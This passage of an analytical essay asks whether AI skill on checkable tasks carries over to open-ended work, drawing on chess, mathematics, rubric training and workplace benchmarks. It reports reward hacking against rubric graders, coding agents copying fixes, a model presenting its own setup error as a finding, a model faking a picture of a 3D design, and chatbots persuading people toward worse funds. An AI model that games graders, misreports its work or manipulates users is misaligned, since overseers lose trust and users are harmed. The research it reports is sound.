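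None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's persuasion prediction as worded, because changing your opinion of a policy isn't acting against your own interest. In a test with real money from the same project, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. Donating does cost the giver money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed that example.

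Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, come closer to testing the prediction. They asked people online to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points, and telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome didn't weaken the effect. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less. This is evidence against the prediction, but it is weak. People who pick a worse fund because of bad advice think they are serving their own interests. Beating paid advisers in an online experiment is also easier than beating trained salespeople or professional con artists, and choosing the wrong virtual fund is much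 less serious than doing something dangerous.

### Does more skill win in strategy?

Forecasting and persuasion matter to the wider dispute partly because people imagine a very capable AI using them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Harvard computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued against this idea in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). "Three-dimensional chess" means strategy too far-sighted for ordinary people to follow.

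Predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one for tomorrow, but for a day two months from now neither does much better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, so extra intelligence should be most useful for short tasks with clear results, and people can use AI tools for those. They conclude that a human chief executive with good AI tools for analysis, coding and drafting would be a match for an AI chief executive with its own long-term plans, because the AI's extra ability would be of little use over the long term.

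A simple model of a chaotic system shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would delay the point where the forecast becomes useless by only about twenty days, because the error grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

Strategists don't have to predict the distant future if they can keep adjusting. A company that grows 10% a year will be about 17 times its original size after thirty years, while one that grows 7% will be under 8 times its size, though the faster company was only slightly better each year. Similarly, chess engines don't calculate from the opening to checkmate, and they beat people by making slightly better moves many times in a row. Barak and Edelman's argument is a good reply to the idea of an AI with a brilliant thirty-year plan, but a much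 weaker one to the idea of an AI that is a little better at everything and acts quickly.

It also matters whether the human chief executive is really making the decisions. If her tools are good enough, she may approve whatever they recommend, as people do with chess engines. Barak and Edelman could answer that she would still choose the goals and could dismiss a tool that served her badly. But she could do that only if she could tell, and the fund experiment suggests that people aren't always good at this.

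They also point out that the people who run governments and large companies aren't the most intelligent people in society. These leaders tend to score above average on tests of mental ability, but not above doctors, for example. This suggests that intelligence beyond a certain level isn't what gets people into power. However, this evidence only covers differences within the human range, where luck, ambition and social skill can easily outweigh a few points on a test. The AI Futures Project similarly notes that there is no good answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. The evidence about leaders is quite relevant if AI ends up only slightly above the best people, but hardly relevant if it ends up far above them.

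### What chess at odds shows

Chess players have long given weaker opponents a head start by removing one of their own pieces, a practice called playing at *odds*. These games show how much skill is worth against an opponent with more resources.

Small handicaps aren't enough for the best human chess players to beat top engines. In 2016 the engine Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, a different advantage in each of four games, such as an extra pawn or several free opening moves, and still won the match 2½–1½. But in 2020, when Komodo played six games without one of its knights against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, it lost 5–1.

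Under the Elo formula, Smerdon's score of five out of six corresponds to a lead of 280 points. Komodo's rating was roughly 900 points above his, so the missing knight was worth about 1,200 points in that match. This estimate is rough because six games is a small sample and engines and people have separate rating pools. An amateur rated 1,500 would be about 1,900 points below Komodo. Even with the same handicap, he would be about 700 points behind, and the engine would be expected to score 98% of the points.

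The handicap a player can overcome depends on how many mistakes the opponent makes. An engine that starts a knight down would always lose against perfect play. Ordinary engines handle such positions poorly because they assume that the opponent will find the best reply. Once they are a knight down, they rate nearly every position as lost and have little reason to prefer a tricky one. Leela Chess Zero's developers have since trained versions for odds games, which learned to keep the position complicated so that a person is more likely to go wrong. These versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, which suggests that the earlier matches understated what an engine can overcome. Their success also depends on the speed of the games, because people make fewer mistakes when they have more time to think.

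Conflicts outside chess differ in ways that could help either side. An AI that began with no money, legal rights or physical presence would be missing much more than a knight, and its opponents could consult each other, use AI of their own and change the rules. But a skilled strategist in the real world can gain allies and money along the way, while chess players can't recruit new pieces. A well-chosen surprise can also outweigh a large head start, as when Kellin Pelrine used the ring trick to beat KataGo at Go despite giving it nine extra stones.

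## The reply that the list of fields keeps growing

People have usually explained why a field was easy for AI only after AI had mastered it. After Deep Blue won, chess looked like a matter of fast calculation. After AlphaGo, Go looked like a closed game that a program could practise by playing itself. Protein structure turned out to have a huge archive of measurements, and programming contests and mathematics turned out to have automatic checkers.

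Each of these explanations is true. The reply is that doubters who identify a field's special feature only after AI has succeeded there can't predict where the list will stop. The list has already grown from games to include laboratory science, programming and mathematics. On this view, it is reasonable to expect it to keep growing until it covers nearly everything.

### Warning signs named in advance

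The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives an angry version of this reply in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written in September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. He recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if an AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. When one did, many doubters said that nobody had ever denied AI could do this, and named some other feat that would change their minds. Aaronson calls this a "neverending shell game". He thinks that people in 2006, shown the news from the weeks before he wrote, would have seen the start of runaway progress in AI.

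The Riemann hypothesis was proved two months later, and Yudkowsky made a more specific argument, which Mowshowitz quotes in full. Yudkowsky wrote that until then, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for three decades. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the result to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

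Like Yudkowsky, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland named this test early. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, quotes him saying in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I’d want to meet". The proof also came much sooner than expected. A few days before the announcement, the central Metaculus forecast was 2035, and Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, adds that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

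Aaronson's complaint is fair against anyone who said that machines would never do research mathematics, or not for a century. But it can be reasonable to change a test. People chose chess and later the Riemann hypothesis as tests because the best human minds found them hard, and they assumed that a machine would have to be good at most other things first. That assumption was wrong for chess. Williams thinks it might be wrong again, and that AI models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

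Some tests that look newly invented were proposed earlier. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström describes a fellow researcher who told him, less than a week after the proof, that AI lacks real creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström sees this as frantic moving of goalposts, and for this researcher it may have been. But Ord had published the same objection in August, three months before the proof, so it isn't just an excuse made up afterwards.

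Other people suggested that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. There is a little evidence for this, since the mathematician Alessandro Masullo has been working without AI on a separate proof of more than 900 pages, though he says it has problems and is far from ready. Häggström reports that Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher, accepted that the problem may have been easier than expected, but replied that much better AI algorithms may also be easier to find than expected.

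Yudkowsky claimed only that the methods should extend to anything people can definitely test, which is almost what Wei predicted in 2025 with verifier's law. Both would have expected AI to solve hard problems in formal mathematics eventually, and neither prediction covers tasks that nobody can test. So the proof is strong evidence that AI is progressing faster than forecasters thought, but much weaker evidence about which kinds of task it will be able to do.

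### Who scores each field

The table lists AI's main successes in date order, along with how people or machines judged them. Four of the fields are new here. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the board game Stratego, in which players can't tell which of their opponent's pieces is which. Swift, from the University of Zurich, flew a small racing drone using its own camera, after practising mostly in simulation. DeepMind's GraphCast learned to forecast the weather from about forty years of records. AI improved greatly at finding software flaws during 2026, but there is no agreed comparison with the best human experts.

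| Field | Result | What scores it | How fast | Did people set the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beat the world champion, 1997 | the rules | when the game ends | yes |
| Go | beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | the rules | when the game ends | yes |
| Poker | beat leading professionals, 2017 and 2019 | chips won over thousands of hands | seconds per hand | yes |
| Protein structure | about as accurate as measurement for most single proteins, 2020 | laboratory measurements | seconds, once a laboratory has done its work | yes |
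| Stratego | top three on a site for human players, 2022 | the rules | when the game ends | yes |
| Drone racing | won most races against three champions, 2023 | a clock | seconds per lap | yes |
| Weather forecasting | beat the leading conventional computer forecast on about 90% of measures, 2023 | later observations | days, or seconds on past weather | yes |
| Programming contests | solved all twelve problems at a world final, 2025 | hidden tests | seconds | yes |
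| Persuasion by text | beat champion debaters, 2026 | listeners' ratings | minutes | yes |
| Open mathematical problems | proved the Riemann hypothesis and others, 2026 | Lean or expert readers | up to a day with Lean, much longer without | yes |
| Finding software flaws | rapid progress, 2026 | a program that detects crashes | seconds | yes in training, less so in real searches |

The scoring column supports the reply. The early entries are games, where the rules decide who won. Later entries are scored using archives of measurements, programs that run other programs, and in one case listeners' reported opinions. Drone racing takes place in the physical world, and a simulator can only approximate the air and the motors. Anyone who said in 2016 that AI would only ever win at board games was proved wrong within a few years.

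The last column hardly changes. Frank's *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) makes this point about mathematics, where people gave the AI both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Software flaws come closest to an exception. In training, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gave its model a piece of software and a description of one known flaw, and asked for an input that would trigger it. A program accepted the input only if the software crashed in the right way at the right place. Someone searching for unknown flaws has no such description, and must decide where to look and which crashes are dangerous.

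### Turning vague tasks into checkable ones

The list can also grow because people find ways to score tasks they couldn't score before. The main tools are simulated workplaces, models trained to judge as experts do, and *rubrics*, which are written checklists of what a good answer contains.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. A language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote 7 to 20 items that could each be judged separately. It labelled them essential, important, optional, or a pitfall to avoid. Another model then marked each attempted answer. In one version the reward was

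$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. Essential items had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. For example, suppose a rubric has two essential items, one important one and one optional one, which add up to 3. An answer that satisfies one essential item and the optional one scores 1.3/3, or about 0.43. A Lean check fits the same formula as a rubric with a single item.

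The researchers trained a small model with these rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by doctors. In one comparison, a model trained with rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on a judge's overall mark out of ten. Rubrics written by people did about as well as those written by a model that had seen a reference answer. Using one generic checklist for every question worked much worse.

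Simulated workplaces extend this from single answers to whole jobs. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a computer parts shop with over 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. The model acts as a customer support agent with 23 software tools. It might have to find out whether a customer can still return a part, which means checking the purchase date, the return policy and the product's condition. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, and a judge model scored the results.

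The researchers trained an existing model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 of these tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its pass rate on 150 tasks it hadn't seen rose from 25% to 37%, where passing meant satisfying every item. It also made smaller gains on three outside tests. With only 150 test tasks, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of training environment. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary office job can provide a training signal, though the trained model failed almost two-thirds of the test tasks and was far from superhuman.

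Building such a shop takes a lot of work, but models can now do much of it. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi produced thousands of simulated workplaces:

1. A planning model designs a workplace, looks up realistic details on the web, and picks the software it needs.
2. Other models write the files and fill the databases, using local imitations of real software that can be reset after each attempt.
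3. A reviewing model checks that names, totals and dates agree across the files.
4. Another model explores the workplace and writes tasks with yes-or-no items. Programs check the items with definite answers, such as whether a database holds the right value, and a language model judges the rest.
5. Models of different abilities attempt the tasks. A reviewer then loosens items that reject good work and tightens items that accept incomplete work.

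This gives vague work most of the properties that made games easy to learn. Attempts take few resources and do no harm, the workplace can be reset to the same state, and a score arrives quickly. *MiMo-V2.6* applies this approach to taste as well. In the task of designing an attractive website, a judge compares the model's attempts and gives more reward to the clearly better ones.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) goes further and replaces the office software with a language model, which reads each action the trainee takes and writes a plausible reply. After this training, a model's score rose from about 58 to 65 on tasks that use two applications and from about 27 to 35 on tasks that use three. On the three-application tasks, training with the simulated software worked better than training with the real software.

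Tests have changed in the same way. *OfficeTown* (2026) contains 406 tasks from 23 simulated organisations, assigned by people in 139 jobs. One task gives the model the geometry of a metal part and asks it to compare two ways of clamping it for machining. The grading rubrics average about twelve items per task, and the model can't see them when it starts. It must therefore work out part of what a good result would be, although somebody has already written that down for the grader.

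Judging work without a rubric is much slower. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on realistic professional work, experts compared results from people and models without being told which were which, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Each step of Xiaomi's main training run used about 25,000 attempts. If an expert spent an hour judging each one, a single step would take about twelve years of full-time work. OpenAI therefore trained a model to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

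A grader like that would be quite useful if its mistakes were random, because roughly ten times as many comparisons would make up for them, and comparisons by a model are inexpensive. Mistakes that follow a pattern are a much bigger problem.

### Models that learn to please the grader

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score for an answer into three parts:

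$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise averages out over many attempts, but bias doesn't, because the judge makes the same mistake every time. If a judge tends to give long answers too much credit, long answers get more reward and the model learns to write them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained copies of a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three much stronger models marked the same answers with the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the rubric points that the model had just started to earn, and counted a point as wrongly awarded only if all three panel models rejected it.

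With the weak grader, the share of new points awarded wrongly rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the model was mostly learning to get credit from the grader without meeting the rubric. The largest group of errors, about a third, came from items that required two things when the answer supplied only one. Larger models trained on the medical questions showed the same rise. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't increase.

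This casts some doubt on the earlier success with rubrics, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to mark the HealthBench answers. Some of the gain may have come from learning the grader's biases, but probably not all of it, since their models also improved on multiple-choice science questions, where the marking leaves little room for bias.

A better grader doesn't solve the whole problem, because the rubric can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare a model's answers to medical questions before and after training with the better grader. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including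 something and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, perhaps because it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so they may have biases too.

Developers have defences against models that game their training scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model can't rely on any one item being scored. Removing 30 to 50% of the items worked best, and it raised the marks a stronger judge gave on questions outside the training set. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi had a separate model look for ways to cheat in each coding task, and fixed the tasks until that model could find no more. Models in earlier runs had, for example, downloaded a newer version of the program they were supposed to repair and copied the fix. In the final run, confirmed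 cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, though that figure excludes any cheating the auditors missed.

The rubric experiments therefore show that developers can train models on vague tasks, but the experiments add none of these tasks to the list of superhuman results. The score in chess works even for play far beyond any human's, because a win counts no matter how strange the moves look. A rubric based on an expert's answer rewards a model for including what the expert included, and may give no credit for a better idea that the expert never had. Comparing attempts avoids this limit, but only if the judge can tell which of two excellent attempts is better.

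### What another success is worth

The objection about cheap feedback left two theories standing: AI will eventually master everything, including open-ended work, or it will master only checkable tasks. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if AI masters everything}}{\text{chance of the evidence if AI masters only checkable tasks}}$$

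The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

| Evidence in some period | Chance if AI masters everything | Chance if it masters only checkable tasks | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| another success on a checkable task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| a success on an unscored task | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| no success on an unscored task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

Someone who starts with even odds that AI will master everything should still have even odds after hearing about another checkable success, or about ten or fifty more. One clear success on an unscored task would raise the probability from 50% to about 86%. A period without one would lower it from 50% to about 31%, if people were seriously trying and would have noticed a success.

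The chances in the top row might not be exactly equal. If a checkable success had a chance of 0.9 under one theory and 0.85 under the other, ten independent successes would multiply the odds by about 1.8. But a few companies produced most of the recent successes with very similar training methods, so they count as closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to ten.

The growing list does count heavily against a third theory, that AI will stall around human level even on checkable tasks. If that theory gave each new success a chance of 0.2, each one would favour either of the other theories by 4.5 to 1. Aaronson describes doubters who hold this third theory, and their position is now very hard to defend. But the same successes are not evidence against people who expected them and whose doubts are about tasks without a score.

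Rubrics complicate the comparison because, if people could write a good enough rubric for every kind of work, AI would master everything by mastering checkable tasks, and the two theories would predict the same future. The most informative results therefore come from having judges who haven't seen the rubric evaluate a model trained on it. The model in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues did badly on this test, but it was small and the researchers ran each version of the training only once.

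A recent physics result shows what an unscored success might look like. In late November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper he wrote with GPT-6 Astra. It proposes a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists have wanted for most of a century. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the paper recovers some known results, including a standard formula for the entropy of black holes, but that physicists are still arguing about it.

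Other AI results that month came with Lean proofs that a computer could check at once, but no similar tool can decide whether a theory of gravity is right. If physicists came to accept the theory, that would be better evidence of open-ended ability than another theorem. The evidence would still be imperfect, because a specialist worked on the paper throughout and the known formulas provided partial checks.

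### Fields that people chose because they looked winnable

A list of successes leaves out the failures. Developers pick fields where they expect to succeed, and they are more likely to publish successes. If laboratories had tried AI in 40 fields and it had surpassed the best people in ten, the table of successes would look the same as if they had tried only those ten. OpenAI's October release is more informative than most because the company said how many problems it had tried. The model had results for only about 9% of them.

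Claude's result on the Riemann hypothesis came out of a failed attempt. In August 2026, as Scientific American reported, a team at Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude soon gave up and worked on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Anthropic published the failure together with the result, which it called an unintended by-product. If Claude had found nothing, the public would probably not have heard about the attempt.

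Choosing which tasks to turn into rubrics introduces a similar bias. Mehta and colleagues kept their rubric items factual and specific so that a judge model could mark them reliably. This is sensible, but it means that people are turning the work that is easiest to score into training tasks first.

Naming a test in advance removes part of the bias. Once people had named the Riemann hypothesis, no company could replace it with an easier problem and claim the same success. This is the best part of Yudkowsky's argument, and it makes the result better evidence of AI's mathematical ability than most of the October results are.

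Some of the bias remains, because people had named several famous problems and tend to remember the one that was solved. Häggström, for example, wanted to cite a 2019 blog post by Scott Alexander as another early mention of the Riemann hypothesis, but when he checked, Alexander had written about P versus NP, which is still open. The people who named a problem in mathematics had also already chosen the field where answers can be checked most strictly. Naming a problem in advance protects against picking an easy problem within mathematics, but not against the possibility that mathematics is an unusually easy field for AI.

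A fairer test of the reply would be an open-ended task that people name now, with agreed judges and a deadline. The question-posing test that Häggström's colleague suggested is open-ended enough, but it could take a long time to judge. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and David Hilbert did not put it on his list of problems for the coming century until 1900.

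## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work

One way to find out whether AI can get past checkable work is to give tasks that no program can score reliably to models that already excel at checkable ones, and ask people to judge the results. This is quicker than waiting for a success on an unscored task.

### What a clean experiment requires

Comparing two commercial models can't show whether practice in mathematics transfers to other work, because the models differ in size, in the text they learned from and in much else. A clean experiment would start from a single model:

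1. Copy the model. Train one copy on mathematics and code with automatic rewards, and leave the other alone.
2. Give both copies open-ended tasks that neither has practised, such as planning a research project.
3. Ask experts to compare the results without telling them which copy produced which.

Researchers can test whether skill carries over by training one copy of a model on checkable tasks, leaving another copy without that training, and having experts compare the two copies' open-ended work. If the experts prefer the trained copy's work, the training carried over, because nothing else differs between the copies. Outsiders can't run this test on the leading models because they don't have the versions from before the training.

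Some of the rubric experiments come fairly close, though they trained on rubrics and simulated office work instead of mathematics. Mehta and colleagues' model improved more on new tasks in its simulated computer shop than on outside tests, which is roughly what partial transfer would look like. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the gain in rubric score didn't even carry over to the quality of the answers, according to judges who couldn't see the rubric.

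Chess is another rough check. It has clear rules and rewards careful calculation, so it should favour a model that is good at mathematics. The best general-purpose models now play respectably, probably in part because they have read about chess, but they are still well behind Queen, the language model that reached its level by practising chess specifically.

Trials on real work test whether skill transfers between much less similar tasks than these experiments do, but they are worse at isolating causes. Programming is the best field to examine because the same models have entered contests and done real programming work.

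### From contest code to code that a maintainer would accept

A contest program has to pass hidden tests within a few hours, and nobody looks at it afterward. Most paid programming involves changing software that other people will have to maintain. A programmer proposes a change as a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the software, decides whether to merge it into the main version.

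METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after allowing for maintainers' inconsistency. At that rate, a model that passed the tests on 60% of the problems would produce changes fit to merge on only about 30%.

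The agents in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. They had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected can read the comments and try again. METR therefore didn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do.

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, argued that people can now take correct code for granted and should ask whether models write good code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task in that version gives an agent a real, hard problem from an open-source project. Hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers check the agent's change. The rubric covers whether the change breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

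Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the company's November comparison, 49.1%, although general-purpose models had already solved every problem at a world programming final. The score doesn't directly compare models with people, because maintainers also reject many changes from good human programmers, especially newcomers who don't know a project's conventions.

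FrontierCode is also less open-ended than real software work. Someone has already found and described the problem, and maintainers have written down what they want. Because a rubric can be used to grade many attempts, developers could train on tasks like these. If a model scored 90% next year, it might have acquired a maintainer's judgement from other training, or it might have been trained to satisfy maintainers' checklists. The benchmark is therefore most useful as a test of transfer while nobody is training for it.

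### What AI did to programmers' output

For a while, it was unclear whether AI made software developers faster or slower. METR (2026) had found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks with AI, using data from February to June 2025. It began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the speed-up.

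In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 28 months of data from one software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

Developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than the others, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. He et al. compared each developer with their own earlier record, then divided out the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is 1.4/1.1, a gain of about 27%.

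The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Under the strictest controls, the gain at the observed level of use was about 50%. Longer working weeks accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were also larger and included a higher proportion of new features and bug fixes, so developers weren't just cutting their work into smaller pieces.

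The gain was concentrated in newer projects and barely present in the oldest code. One explanation is that old code depends on decisions nobody wrote down, and contests don't test knowledge of such decisions. But he and his colleagues didn't establish the reason.

With more code to review, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automatic review soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but it reflects only the faults that somebody noticed, and people were looking less closely. The company had bought unlimited access to the tools and encouraged everyone to use them, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

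Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied what happens after someone writes code. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, they matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of AI tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

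| Measure | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at each stage towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. Their model has several layers, but a single layer with equal weights already shows the effect:

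$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, and $Y$ is the finished output. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, so does $Y$. Multiplying the code by 2.8 while $H$ stays at 1 raises output only to 1.24, and an infinite amount of code would raise it to 1.26.

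The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues tracked, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take a long time to find good ones, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

The study shows that being extremely productive at the most checkable part of a job can leave the final output only modestly higher. The shrinking effect doesn't prove that AI can't do the later stages, because people were still doing much of the reviewing and releasing, whether or not AI could have done it.

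### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this more directly by giving models its own staff's work. The idea began with Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who tried to hand his tasks over to AI in early 2026 and found that it failed all of them.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger trial in October. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the rubrics listed what Epoch would expect of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%.

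Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected that the result was too strange to be true, but nothing in the task forced GPT-6 Astra to notice this. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while a human designer made a simple one.

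Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the rubric doesn't mean a system is 65% of the way to automating the work. Some items are much easier than others, and a person still has to find and fix every mistake in work that meets two-thirds of the standard.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round in November with six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

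The models' main weaknesses were in research. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which may be the most serious weakness. AlphaZero could improve by playing itself because the rules determined which player had won. A model that can't recognize better research has no comparable signal to learn from, unless people keep correcting it.

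No model met the standard on any task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks as soon as AI can do them, only tasks that AI fails will remain.

### Paid projects from start to finish

Epoch's trial covers one small organization. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. People compare the AI's finished work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good.

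When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on six projects, or 2.5%. The top rate later rose to 4.17%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 projects. The margin of error is nearly 5 points if the projects are a fair sample. The top rate thus rose more than sixfold in less than a year, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Even so, Fable 5 fell short of the professional on more than four projects in five.

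Some of the sixfold rise comes from changes that made the test fairer to AI, rather than from better models. The testers gave the newer agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the default, because it costs more to run.

The testers also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent that opened both versions and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. They adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier models, which people had passed on 3.3% of projects. It then greatly overrated newer models that it hadn't seen:

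| Model | Rate according to people | Rate according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Still, the AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge's absolute scores were wrong because proper checking means opening files in specialist software and inspecting them, which agents do badly. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that supposedly showed its 3D model, but the 3D model itself was crude and misshapen. A judge that looked only at the picture would have overrated the design, and training against such a judge would reward models for faking the picture.

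On this index, the kind of work matters more to AI's success than its length. The success rate didn't fall on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current agents still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

AI does better on office work that mostly involves documents. *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, a company that hires experts to build tests for AI, includes multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score, 75.5%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. This result and the freelance result use different scales, so the fivefold gap between them doesn't measure how much easier banking is to automate than freelance design. But spreadsheets and contracts consist of text and numbers, which language models handle well, while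 much of the freelance work is visual.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Some of the gap at work comes from unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

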